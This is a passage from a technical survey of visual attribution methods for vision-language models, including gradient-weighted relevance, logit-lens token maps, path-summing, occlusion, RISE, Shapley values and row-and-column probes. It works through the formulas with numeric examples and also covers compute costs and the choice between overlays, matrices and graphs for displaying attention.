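A head with a large weight but no effect on the answer adds nothing to the map. Removing negative values comes from Chefer and colleagues' earlier method, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which uses it to map what supports one particular class. It also prevents two negative links in a row from multiplying to a positive value, which would turn evidence against the answer into evidence for it. However, the map then cannot show that a patch counted against the answer. If one head's weight on a patch adds 1.2 to the score and another's subtracts 1.2, the two cancel, but the patch still appears with a relevance of 0.6.

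For a model such as LXMERT, which has separate attention steps for words and objects, the method keeps four tables. Rᵗⁱ holds the relevance of each image token to each text token, Rⁱᵗ the reverse, and Rᵗᵗ and Rⁱⁱ the relevance within the text and within the image. Before the first layer, every token is relevant only to itself:

Rᵗᵗ = I, Rⁱⁱ = I, Rᵗⁱ = 0, Rⁱᵗ = 0

When words gather from words, the update is

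Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā · Rᵗᵗ

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + Ā · Rᵗⁱ

The second line is there because a word may already contain image information and pass it on to other words. When words gather from the image, the update is

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ · Ā · R̄ⁱⁱ

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā · Rⁱᵗ

The superscript T after the bracket swaps rows and columns. The bar over R means the code subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back. Gradients usually make the accumulated part small, so without this step each token's relevance to itself would far outweigh it. When the image gathers information from the text, t and i swap places.

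VisualBERT puts word and image tokens in one sequence, so it needs only one table and the first rule, R ← R + Ā · R. In both models, the developer reads the row for the classification token, an extra token whose final vector the model uses to choose an answer.

The two-patch example shows the effect of the gradient. For "yellow", let the gradients in layer 2 be +1 on the word's link to patch 1 and −1 on its link to patch 2. In layer 1, let them be 0.5 on both of patch 1's links and zero elsewhere. Patch 1's row after layer 1 is then 1.1 for itself and 0.4 for patch 2. The word gets 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 from patch 1 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 from patch 2, a split of 73 to 27. If "green" has the opposite signs in layer 2, patch 2 gets all the image relevance, even though the attention weights are the same as for "yellow".

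A cell therefore holds accumulated support for one answer. It isn't a share and has no fixed upper limit, so values can be compared within a map but not safely between maps. The method needs every head's attention table and a backward pass, the computation that produces gradients in training, so it only works with open models. The small gradients also weaken the tracing. If the rows of Ā sum to 0.01, a path through one intermediate token carries about a hundredth as much as a direct link. With a single sequence and no normalisation, the map can then come close to a plain sum of the layers.

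In a decoder, mistakenly reading a word's own row instead of the row that produced it can still give a convincing map of raw attention, as in the strawberry example. With gradients, the same mistake gives a blank map, because the word's own row comes too late to affect the word's score, so the gradients for that row are all zero.

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* adapts the method to decoders. It adds the identity to each layer's gradient-weighted table, divides every row by its sum, and multiplies the tables from the last K layers together, as in rollout. Normalising the rows keeps the product stable in deep models. However, the printed formula takes the positive part of the gradient of the training loss, which falls as the chosen token becomes more likely. Taken literally, the formula keeps the weights that made the token less likely, so anyone who reuses it should reverse the gradient's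 sign first.

### Extending relevance to a whole response

Chefer and colleagues worked with models that choose one answer or detect one object at a time. Current models write sentences and have many more layers. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) applied their 2021 rule to Qwen2.5-VL-32B and compared the maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was −0.15 using all layers and 0.17 using only the last 12. Rollout's correlation was close to zero. Shen's own method, also called GLIMPSE, therefore weights heads, layers and words separately.

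Within a layer, it starts from the same positive products of gradient and attention. A head gets more weight if its attention is high, on average, in the places where the gradient is positive. Each layer then gets a weight

α(ℓ) ∝ g(ℓ) · exp(0.2 ℓ)

where g(ℓ) is the total size of the layer's gradients and the exponential favours deep layers. If E(ℓ) is the layer's combined table with each row scaled to sum to 1, the update is

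R ← R + (I + α(ℓ) E(ℓ)) · R

The extra identity matrix doubles the old table at every step. Rescaling the finished map cancels the doubling but leaves the same map as halving α would.

This gives one map for each word of the response. To combine them, GLIMPSE weights word t by

β(t) ∝ p(t) · a(t)

where p(t) is the probability the model assigned to the word and a(t) is the word's average relevance to the tokens of the prompt. The final image map is the sum of the word maps multiplied by these weights. A second map colours the prompt, with each word's average relevance to the image in place of a(t). A cell in the image map is thus a weighted average of support over the response, and computing it takes one backward pass per generated token.

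Shen asked the model what was in some dishes on a table, and the answer included noodles that were not there. The map for "noodles" highlighted an area with nothing like noodles in it. Because the model had assigned the word a low probability, that map had little weight in the combined map. Shen presents this as an advantage, but "noodles" is the word a viewer would most want to check, so the separate word maps have to stay available.

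The depth factor contributes most to the map's agreement with human attention. Replacing the head weights with a plain average lowered the agreement from 1.01 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 means no better than the map's own average. Removing the depth factor lowered it to −0.21. Before the gradients are applied, the factor gives the top 20 layers about 98% of the weight, which explains why leaving out the lowest 40% of the layers changed almost nothing. Shen reports the settings that gave the best quantitative results. Other studies suggest that models match words to image parts in early or middle layers, so a factor that gives those layers almost no weight may produce a map that looks right to people but leaves out the stage where the model found the object.

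### Reading image tokens through the vocabulary

A different family of methods needs neither attention weights nor gradients. To produce a word, a decoder multiplies the last vector at the current position by a large matrix with one vector for each entry in its vocabulary, and the entry with the highest product is the most likely next word. The same multiplication works at the positions of the image tokens, although the model never writes anything there. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives each patch a score for any word. If hⱼ is the final vector of image token j and w is the vocabulary vector of "fork", then

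a[j] = max(0, hⱼ · w)

The token activation map (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*) starts from this score. It uses the vocabulary matrix and the final vectors from one forward pass, so it also works with fast attention routines that don't store attention weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues noticed a fault in the raw maps. When Qwen2-VL-2B had already mentioned a plate in its caption, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. They attribute this to interference from preceding words and estimate it with a weighted average of the maps of all earlier words, including those of the prompt:

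e = Σₖ rₖ aₖ / Σₖ rₖ

Here aₖ is the map of earlier word k, and rₖ is the score that "fork" gets at the position of that word, with negative scores set to zero. An earlier "fork" gets a weight of zero, so that the word isn't subtracted from itself. The refined map is

a′ = a − s · e, with s = (a · e) / (e · e)

This s is the least-squares solution, the factor that makes s · e as close to a as possible. Suppose two patches show the plate, one shows the fork and one shows the table. If the raw map for "fork" is (4, 4, 6, 0) and the interference map is (5, 5, 1, 0), then s is 46/51, or 0.90. Subtracting s · e from a gives (−0.5, −0.5, 5.1, 0), and setting the negative values to zero leaves only the fork.

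The subtraction fails when the maps of two words should highlight the same region. If "red" has the map (5, 5, 0) and "apple" has (6, 6, 0), s is 1.2 and nothing remains for "apple". Question answering is prone to this problem. After "What colour is the banana?", the prompt word "banana" may contribute to the interference map for "yellow", and subtracting it could erase the fruit from the answer's map.

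A filter then removes isolated bright cells. For each cell, it sorts the nine values in the surrounding 3 × 3 window and takes a weighted average, with the greatest weight on the median. This also dims small objects. If the weights sum to 1, a single bright cell among eight zeros falls to about 6% of its value.

Calling the subtraction "estimated causal inference" is an overstatement, since the method never changes an input or an internal value to measure the effect. The interference explanation is also doubtful for a decoder that receives the image before the text. Its image tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the word "plate" in the caption cannot have altered their vectors. The plate would show up in the raw map for "fork" even if the caption never mentioned it, presumably because patches that score high for one word also score high for related ones. The subtraction uses the earlier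 words as a list of things likely to be highlighted by mistake.

For the same reason, the raw map for "banana" is identical for every question about the photo, and a developer can draw one for "giraffe" just as easily. A cell's value shows how strongly the patch's final vector points towards a word, not whether the answer drew on that patch.

ERCR, the method in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps this readout but changes what goes into it and what is removed from it. An object's evidence may be split over several cells, depending on where the grid falls. ERCR therefore runs the photo through the model at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, reads the same word from each version, rescales the three maps to a common range and averages them on the original grid. Averaging preserves evidence that recurs at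 all three sizes and weakens peaks that appear at only one. However, two of the three maps come from resized photos that the model did not use to produce its answer.

For the subtraction, ERCR compares what the model was about to predict at each earlier text position with what it was about to predict at the current one. It takes the 50 most likely tokens at each and measures their rank-biased overlap:

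r = (1 − p) Σ over depths d of pᵈ⁻¹ · (number of tokens shared by the two top-d lists) / d

With p at 0.8, the top of the lists counts most, so two lists that differ only in the order of their first two tokens score about 0.8. Each earlier word then gets a weight proportional to 1 − r, so words with unrelated predictions count most. The token activation map instead gives related words the most weight. Liang and colleagues reason that a position with a similar prediction may share real evidence with the current word, which the subtraction should not remove. The factor s comes from the same least-squares formula.

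The related-word and unrelated-word weightings are opposites, yet both clean up the maps, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing a pattern common to most words. Liang and colleagues' results on LLaVA-1.5-7B support this. Their combined score is higher when maps cover the right object and stay dark for words such as "the". It was 31.0 without subtraction, 38.1 after subtracting a plain average of all earlier maps, 39.2 with the related-word weighting and 42.2 with the unrelated-word weighting. On Qwen2-VL-2B, subtraction raised the overlap with objects only from 24.8% to 27.1%, but it raised the area that stayed dark for words such as "the" from 43% to 91%.

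The subtraction also removes much of what it should keep. For words that name an object, only 42% of the map's total inside the object's outline survived, compared with 17% outside it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that useful evidence may disappear when an earlier word refers to the same part of the image. ERCR needs three forward passes instead of one, but only one of them generates the full text, so on Qwen2-VL-2B it took only 1.93 seconds per image, compared with 1.61 for the token activation map.

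### Tracing evidence through written reasoning

Many current models write out several sentences of reasoning before they answer. By the time they answer, the content of the relevant image patch may have passed into a word in that reasoning, such as "badge", and the answer may attend to that word and hardly at all to the patch. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an officer's cap. The key patch ranked 164th out of 176 by direct contribution to the answer, 51st when following only the strongest path through the reasoning, and second when adding up all paths.

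Their method, VTRACE, first builds a table of direct links between all tokens of the input and the response. For a source token i and a later receiving token j, it takes the value vector of i as the head sends it on and subtracts the average such vector for tokens of i's kind (image or prompt text), which removes whatever all patches have in common. It then multiplies the result by the attention weight. The code measures how far this contribution points in the direction in which attention moved j's vector, sets negative results to zero, and averages over layers to get the strength of the link, w(i → j). Unlike rollout, this uses the content of a token as well as its attention weight.

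Next, VTRACE divides the table by its largest entry to get Ŵ and adds up the paths of every length:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + …

Because links only run forwards, no path can be longer than the sequence, so the sum has a finite number of terms. It equals (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I, which the code can compute in one step. Suppose the cap has a direct link of 0.05 to the answer and links of 0.4 to each of two reasoning words, which each have a link of 0.5 to the answer. Its total is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.45. A patch of wall with a direct link of 0.1 and no others stays at 0.1, so it ranks below the cap even though its direct link is stronger.

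VTRACE scores each token by adding up R from that token to the chosen part of the response, then multiplying the sum by 1 plus the total R the token received from earlier tokens. The developer can choose the final answer, one reasoning step or the whole response.

The path sum has two weaknesses. First, the averaged table doesn't record which layer a link came from, so the sum includes paths the network cannot carry out. For instance, a prompt word cannot pass on in layer 5 what it received from a patch in layer 30. Rollout avoids this problem by keeping the layers in order. Second, γ is 1 by default, so long paths get no extra discount. If 1,000 tokens were all linked at strength 0.01, the total from the first to the last would be about 205, of which the direct link contributes 0.01. Scores for a long response could therefore reflect the number of available paths more than the strength of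 any one of them. A smaller γ reduces this effect.

At this point, image and text scores are still not comparable. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier methods put mostly text at the top. When Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs, neither of two such methods had a single image patch among its ten highest-ranked tokens, which included option letters and punctuation. VTRACE corrects the balance by blanking out the image, the prompt text and both in turn, and recording how far the log-probability of the original response falls each time. With D for these drops, the image's contribution is

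φ(image) = ½ (D(image) + D(both) − D(text))

and the text's contribution follows by swapping the two. This is a Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result fairly: it averages what the image adds when it comes in alone and when it joins the text. If the drops are 30 for the image, 50 for the text and 60 for both, the image gets 20 and the text 40. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that the image holds a third of the total. For the dogs, this brought seven patches into the top ten. The order of the patches among themselves does not change. If either contribution is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores as they were, and the caption of such a map should say that image and text are not on the same scale.

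Even with the correction, each token's score is its share of a total, so it depends on how many tokens share that total. If the image holds a third of the total and a 40-token prompt holds the rest, the average text token scores 29 times as much as the average patch when there are 576 patches, and 588 times as much when there are 11,750. Ranking individual image and text tokens together therefore still favours text when the photo is large. As with attention shares, summing the scores within each region would avoid this.

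VTRACE needs attention weights, value vectors and intermediate vectors from one pass over the finished response, plus three more passes for the correction. It doesn't use gradients. In the ablation on Qwen3-VL-8B, leaving out the path sum worsened the results far more than leaving out the correction. The method used 31 GB of memory at about 3,000 tokens, and a photo with 11,750 image tokens would need a table of links with at least 15 times as many cells.

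## Measuring importance by changing the input, and the cost of more inputs

VTRACE blanks out the whole photo to measure how much the image contributed to a response. A developer can also hide part of a photo, run the model again and see how the output changes. These methods don't need attention weights or gradients, so they also work with closed models, and every score comes from an actual change in the output. Their drawback is the computation they require, because each altered photo needs its own forward pass (one run of the model).

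### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photo and recorded the probability that an image classifier gave to the correct label at each position. This method is called occlusion. For a vision-language model, let f be the probability of its original answer, x the photo, and x∖c the photo with cell c covered. The score of the cell is

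s(c) = f(x) − f(x∖c)

In one photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier chose "tennis ball" instead. In a photo of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the output changed most when the square covered the wheel. A map of internal activity and an occlusion map can therefore highlight different parts of the same photo.

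With an 8 × 8 grid, occlusion takes 64 passes for the cells and one for the unaltered photo, 65 in all.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Suppose a photo shows two bananas and the question is "What fruit is on the table?" The model gives "banana" a probability of 0.98. Covering either banana alone lowers the probability to 0.97, and covering both lowers it to 0.30. It stays that high because "banana" is a common answer. Occlusion therefore gives each banana a score of 0.01, hardly more than a patch of wall would get, even though the answer depended on the bananas.

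Occlusion measures whether a part is necessary given the rest of the photo, and here neither banana is, because the other one remains visible. To measure whether a part suffices alone, the code can show only that part and compare the result with an empty photo:

u(c) = f(only c) − f(nothing)

Each banana now gets 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. This score fails when parts have to work together. For the question "Are the two cups the same colour?", suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 when both cups are visible and 0.50 when one or neither is. Each cup is necessary and has an occlusion score of 0.45, but its score when shown alone is 0.

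Small patches make redundancy worse. If a banana covers 50 patches and the code hides one of them, 49 remain, so a patch-level occlusion map may be almost blank even when the answer depends on the banana.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide about half of the photo at a time, in thousands of random patterns. A mask M is 1 where the photo stays visible and 0 where it turns black. The score of pixel λ is the average output over the masks that keep it:

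S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

With N random masks, the code estimates this as

S(λ) ≈ Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ) / (N · E[M])

where E[M] is the chance that a mask keeps a pixel, 0.5 in their experiments. Hiding every pixel independently would allow far too many masks, and slight changes to scattered pixels can upset a classifier. The code therefore draws a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photo, and cuts out a photo-sized piece at a random offset.

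Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another, on photos of 224 × 224 pixels. Some maps were still noisy, especially when objects differed in size. The error of an average over masks shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of masks. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated importance of a pixel visible in 4,000 masks has a standard error of about 0.005, compared with 0.04 for a pixel visible in 50.

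Apart from the effect of smoothing the masks, a pixel's RISE score is the mean prediction when that pixel is included (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020), so a pixel with no influence does not score zero. In the photo of two bananas, if each mask keeps or hides a banana completely, the first banana scores (0.98 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.975. A patch of wall scores 0.805, the average over all four combinations of visible and hidden bananas. A colour scale from 0 to 1 would make the wall look important, but only differences within a RISE map are informative.

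For a sentence, f is the probability of the next word given the photo and the words so far. Petsiuk and colleagues used this to draw separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in a caption. A decoder returns these probabilities for all the words of a finished response in one pass, so one set of masked photos is enough to map every word.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which VTRACE uses to divide a result between image and text, works for any number of parts. If v(S) is the output when only the parts in set S are visible, part i of n gets

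φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is the average gain from adding part i, over all possible orders of adding the parts to an empty photo. The gain is the part's score when shown alone if it comes first, and its occlusion score if it comes last. With two bananas there are no other cases, so each gets (0.67 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.34. Together they get 0.68, the difference in output between the full photo and the empty one. A part that never changes the output gets zero.

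| Score | What it measures | One of two bananas | One of two cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | fall in the output when only this part is missing | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Part shown alone | rise in the output over an empty photo | 0.67 | 0 |
| RISE | average output while this part is visible | 0.975 (wall: 0.805) | 0.725 (wall: 0.61) |
| Shapley value | average gain from adding this part | 0.34 | 0.225 |

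The Shapley value detects both the bananas and the cups, but it cannot show which of them are interchangeable and which only work as a pair.

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) applies the formula to objects that a separate detector finds and outlines. The method, PixelSHAP, turns the original response and the response to each altered photo into embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and uses their cosine similarity as v(S). An object's score therefore measures how much it contributes to keeping the response close in meaning to the original. PixelSHAP needs only the text of the model's responses, so Goldshmidt could run it on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But if the embedding places "the left cup" and "the right cup" close together, an object that determines which phrase the model uses gets a low score.

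How the code hides an object also affects the result. Painting over its exact outline leaves a silhouette that a model may recognise, while painting over a box can hide parts of its neighbours. Goldshmidt paints over the box but leaves the other objects in it visible. He tested this on photos for which GPT-4o had written a question about one object. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, his method ranked that object first in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.6% for exact outlines and 58.1% for plain boxes. Always picking the object nearest the centre would have been right 37.5% of the time. These figures measure how often the top-ranked object is the one the question was meant to be about, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

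The filling can add false evidence too. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of photo on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

*MM-SHAP* uses Shapley values to compare text and image as a whole. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, treat words and patches as parts of one set and calculate the image's share as

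V-SHAP = Σ |φ| over image parts / Σ |φ| over all parts

The text's share, T-SHAP, is the remainder. They take absolute values because a patch that counts against an answer has still influenced it. Their printed formula for φ omits a factor of 1/n, which cancels in the ratio. On captions from a benchmark of linguistic phenomena, the text's share in early models averaged 42% in LXMERT, 51% in CLIP and 56% to 62% in four versions of ALBEF. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to four decoders with 7 billion parameters each and found that text contributed more than the image in every task.

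These shares depend on how finely the code divides the photo. Suppose one half of a patch adds 0.3 to the output and the other half subtracts 0.2. The patch contributes 0.1 to the image's total if it is treated as one part, but 0.5 if it is split in two. A V-SHAP value from 16 patches is therefore hard to compare with one from 576. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this problem by adjusting the number of patches to the length of the text, which usually gave 16 patches in the earlier study and 36 in the later one.

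### How the number of passes grows

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every possible set of visible parts. For 36 objects, that is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, evaluations, which would take 218 years at ten per second. Researchers therefore sample the sets, combine the parts into a few large groups, or both. Parcalabescu and Frank draw 2n + 1 random sets for n parts.

| Parts of the photo | Occlusion | Shapley, exact | Shapley, 2n + 1 samples |
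|---|---|---|---|
| 36 objects | 37 | 69 billion | 73 |
| 64 cells (8 × 8) | 65 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 129 |
| 576 patches | 577 | about 10¹⁷³ | 1,153 |
| 11,750 patches | 11,751 | about 10³⁵³⁷ | 23,501 |

RISE has no fixed place in this table because the developer chooses the number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues needed thousands of masks for a 7 × 7 grid of random values, and a finer grid would need more to produce equally clean maps.

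Goldshmidt hides each object on its own, then some random combinations, which takes only slightly more passes than there are objects. He justifies this with a 92% correlation between the single-object scores and exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from TokenSHAP, an earlier method for text prompts. On photos, hiding single objects is the same as occlusion, which gives each banana a score of 0.01 instead of 0.34. The approximation is therefore least reliable in scenes with several similar objects, unless the sample includes enough combinations.

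Each pass also takes longer when the photo has more tokens. Going from 576 to 11,750 patches requires about 20 times as many passes and at least 20 times as much work per pass, so occlusion at patch level takes at least 400 times as much computation. This is why Shen considers such methods impractical for long responses. However, the regions that the code hides don't have to match the model's tokens. An 8 × 8 grid takes 65 passes at any resolution, but on a photo of 4000 × 3000 pixels each cell covers 500 × 375 pixels, and a small object may fill only a fraction of one cell.

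Both factors affect the published running times. PixelSHAP took 15 to 74 seconds per photo, depending mostly on the model's speed. Parcalabescu and Frank calculated Shapley values for both an answer and the model's explanation of it, to see whether the two depended on the same inputs. This took about 7 minutes per example on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models, which process the photo at five resolutions.

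### Asking about rows and columns

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a cheaper probe. The code cuts the photo into K horizontal and K vertical bands and shows each band to the model alone, with a yes-or-no question about whether the thing in the query is present. It reads the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply and converts them to a probability:

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

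The value of the cell where row i and column j cross is the product of the two probabilities, an operation known as the outer product:

M[i, j] = p_row[i] · p_col[j]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for row 6 and 0.8 for column 3, the cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 passes, compared with 65 for occlusion. The score measures whether a band is enough for the model to recognise the object, so a second banana elsewhere in the photo does not lower the first one's score. A general bias towards "yes" raises all bands alike, and a blank photo gives a flat map.

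The probe can mark cells that contain no object, because it finds rows and columns separately. If one cup is in row 2, column 3 and another is in row 6, column 7, both rows and both columns get a "yes". The map then shows four bright cells, but only two contain a cup. Two objects in the same row don't cause this error, because their columns cross that row only where the objects are.

Narrow bands are also a problem because they leave the model too little to recognise. *AnswerMap* tests different band counts on 296 photos with Qwen3-VL-4B. The model first pointed at the object in question. The score is the map's value at that point minus the map's average, divided by the map's standard deviation, so 0 is chance level. It measures agreement with the model's own pointing, not the accuracy of its answers.

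| Bands per direction | Passes | Agreement with the model's pointing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.14 |
| 17 | 34 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 5, multiplied | 16 | 1.50 |
| 2, 4 and 8, multiplied | 28 | 1.25 |

The probe shrinks photos to 512 pixels on the longer side, so with 40 bands each strip is at most 13 pixels wide. The best single grid had six bands, fewer than the default of eight. The default scored 1.36 on a larger set of 800 photos, so small differences in the table may not hold elsewhere.

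Multiplying the maps from 3 and 5 bands gives finer detail without using narrow bands. Their edges fall in different places and divide each side of the photo into seven pieces. With 2, 4 and 8 bands the edges coincide, so the extra passes add less. The combined map is still a product of one row profile and one column profile, so it too can highlight empty crossings.

The probe also changes the task. The model originally answered a different question using the whole photo, but in the probe it sees strips and answers questions about presence. A query such as "the cup left of the plate" is hard to judge from a vertical strip that contains only the cup. A separate test is needed to check whether the original answer depended on the highlighted area. In the deletion tests in *AnswerMap*, the probe did far better than attention and slightly better than occlusion.

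The probe needs only the probabilities of two words, so it also ran through the API of GPT-6-sol, a closed model whose attention outsiders cannot read. These runs covered only a handful of example images and don't measure how well the probe works. For the query of a truck with the number 14, the 8 × 8 grid took 16 calls and highlighted two trucks in the same rows. Combining several grids took 58 calls and narrowed the map to the correct truck. The probe requires an API that returns word probabilities, whereas PixelSHAP can work from the text alone.

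For open models, *AnswerMap* also gives the time per map on one A100, a data-centre graphics card:

| Method | Forward passes | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from one layer | 1 | 0.07 s | 0.38 s |
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0.59 s | 1.15 s |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.18 s | 1.35 s |
| Row and column probe | 16 | 0.41 s | 1.25 s |
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 | 65 | 1.80 s | 5.90 s |

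These photos were also at most 512 pixels long, or no more than 256 image tokens in Qwen3-VL. At that size, the probe is slightly faster than gradient-weighted relevance on the larger model.

### The memory that attention weights take

Reading attention takes a single pass, but the weights can take more memory than the model itself. For n tokens and H heads at 2 bytes per weight, one layer needs 2Hn² bytes. If the developer wants only the rows of w chosen words, it needs 2Hwn bytes. With 32 heads:

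| Tokens | All weights of one layer | Rows of 20 words in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.2 MB | 0.07 MB |
| 616 | 24 MB | 0.8 MB |
| 10,000 | 6.4 GB | 12.8 MB |

Storing every attention weight for 10,000 tokens across the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B would take 230 GB. Storing only the rows for 20 words from the same heads would take 0.46 GB.

Fast attention routines such as FlashAttention avoid this cost by reading the keys and values in blocks. For each gathering token they keep only three things: the highest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (s) and the weighted sum of the value vectors (o). For each new block with scores aⱼ and values vⱼ, the routine first sets m′ to the higher of m and the block's highest score, and then updates the sums:

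s ← s · exp(m − m′) + Σⱼ exp(aⱼ − m′)

o ← o · exp(m − m′) + Σⱼ exp(aⱼ − m′) · vⱼ

After the last block, o / s equals the standard formula's output, apart from rounding. In the earlier example, "banana" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the fruit, the mug and the table top. If the first block contains the fruit and the mug, the fruit's share is 0.73 after that block. It falls to its true value of 0.67 only when the table top is included, and by then the routine has discarded the first block's scores. The routine therefore has no finished weights to return unless it calculates them again.

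The second calculation needed for a heatmap takes little compute. The developer runs the model with the fast routine, saves the queries of the chosen words and the keys of all tokens, and applies the softmax only to the attention rows for those words. This is enough for averaged maps, image shares and localisation heads. Gradient-weighted relevance needs the full attention tables and gradients of the same size, which doubles the memory.

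Rollout also uses every row, but for one word it does not need all the layers in memory at once. The code can start with that word's row in the last layer and multiply it by one layer's table at a time, working down to the input. Each table, averaged over heads, takes 200 MB for 10,000 tokens, and the code can delete it before building the next.

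## Choosing between an image overlay, a matrix and a graph

A developer can draw a table of attention weights as an overlay on the photo, as a matrix of coloured cells, or as a graph with lines between words and objects. All three show the same numbers, but a question that is easy to answer with one display may take much longer with another. Developers only need to choose between them when the scores link pairs of tokens. An occlusion map has one score for each part of the photo, so an overlay is enough.

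### The same weights in three displays

Suppose the prompt is "Mug behind the banana?" and a detector has found five objects in the photo. In one head, the four words divide their weight among the objects like this:

| | mug | banana | bowl | spoon | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mug" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "behind" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
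| "banana" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An overlay for the word "banana" colours the banana strongly and the bowl more faintly. A reader can see where both objects are and that the banana is in the bowl, which may be why the bowl got 0.25. However, an overlay shows only one row, so four words need four overlays. Averaging the rows into one overlay gives the mug 0.33, the banana 0.31 and every other object 0.16 or less. This averaged overlay would stay the same if the rows for "mug" and "banana" changed places, as they might in a model that confused the two.

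The matrix view colours the 20 cells of the table, so a swap of the two nouns would be obvious. It also shows weak weights, such as the 0.05 from "banana" to the mug. It doesn't show the photo, so if there were two bowls, the reader would have to find out which one the label "bowl 2" refers to.

This problem gets worse with patches because the matrix lays the grid out in a single line. In a 24 × 24 grid, the patch directly below another is 24 columns further along, so an object covering 5 × 5 patches is split into five separate groups of columns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, report that most researchers who studied vision transformers still matched patches to attention weights by looking back and forth between the two.

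The bipartite graph puts the four words on one side and the five objects on the other, with 20 lines whose width depends on the weight. If the software hides lines with weights below 0.30, four remain: "mug" to the mug, "banana" to the banana, and "behind" to both. The word "the" then appears unconnected, although its weights also add up to 1.

Graphs are most useful when there are several layers. Suppose that in the next layer, "behind" gives 0.50 of its weight to the word "banana". In a graph with one column per layer, the reader can follow a line from the banana in the photo to the word "banana" and on to "behind". With matrices, the reader must find the row for "banana" in the first table and then the column for "banana" in the second. In either display, the path shows only that information could have travelled this way, because attention weights don't include the content of the value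 vectors.

| Question | Overlay | Matrix | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where in the photo is the object? | at a glance | only through labels | only through labels |
| Which word goes with which object? | one word at a time | all pairs at once | strong pairs, if there are few lines |
| Is a particular weight small or zero? | hard to see in pale colours | readable in its cell | lost once the line is hidden |
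| What path leads through several layers? | not shown | by matching rows and columns | by following lines |

### Experiments on reading graphs and matrices

Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) tested how well people read matrices and node-link diagrams, the usual drawings of a graph as points joined by lines. In seven tasks on random graphs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities, participants estimated the number of nodes, estimated the number of links, found the most connected node, located a node by its label, checked whether two nodes were linked, looked for a common neighbour, and looked for a path between two nodes. On graphs with more than 20 nodes, they did better with the matrix on most tasks. Path finding was the only task on which they did consistently better with the node-link diagram.

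Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov later ran online experiments with real networks of a few hundred nodes and a wider range of tasks. Their results were more favourable to node-link diagrams, which did better on many questions about connections, while matrices did better on questions about groups of nodes. The size at which a matrix becomes the better choice therefore depends on the task and the network.

Neither experiment used attention data or gave readers a photo to relate the nodes to. In their networks, two nodes were either linked or not, whereas softmax gives every permitted pair of tokens some weight. A bipartite attention graph of 20 words and 36 objects therefore has 56 nodes and all 720 possible lines. The advantage of graphs for following paths probably carries over to attention, but only after the software has removed most of the lines.

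### Graphs of attention

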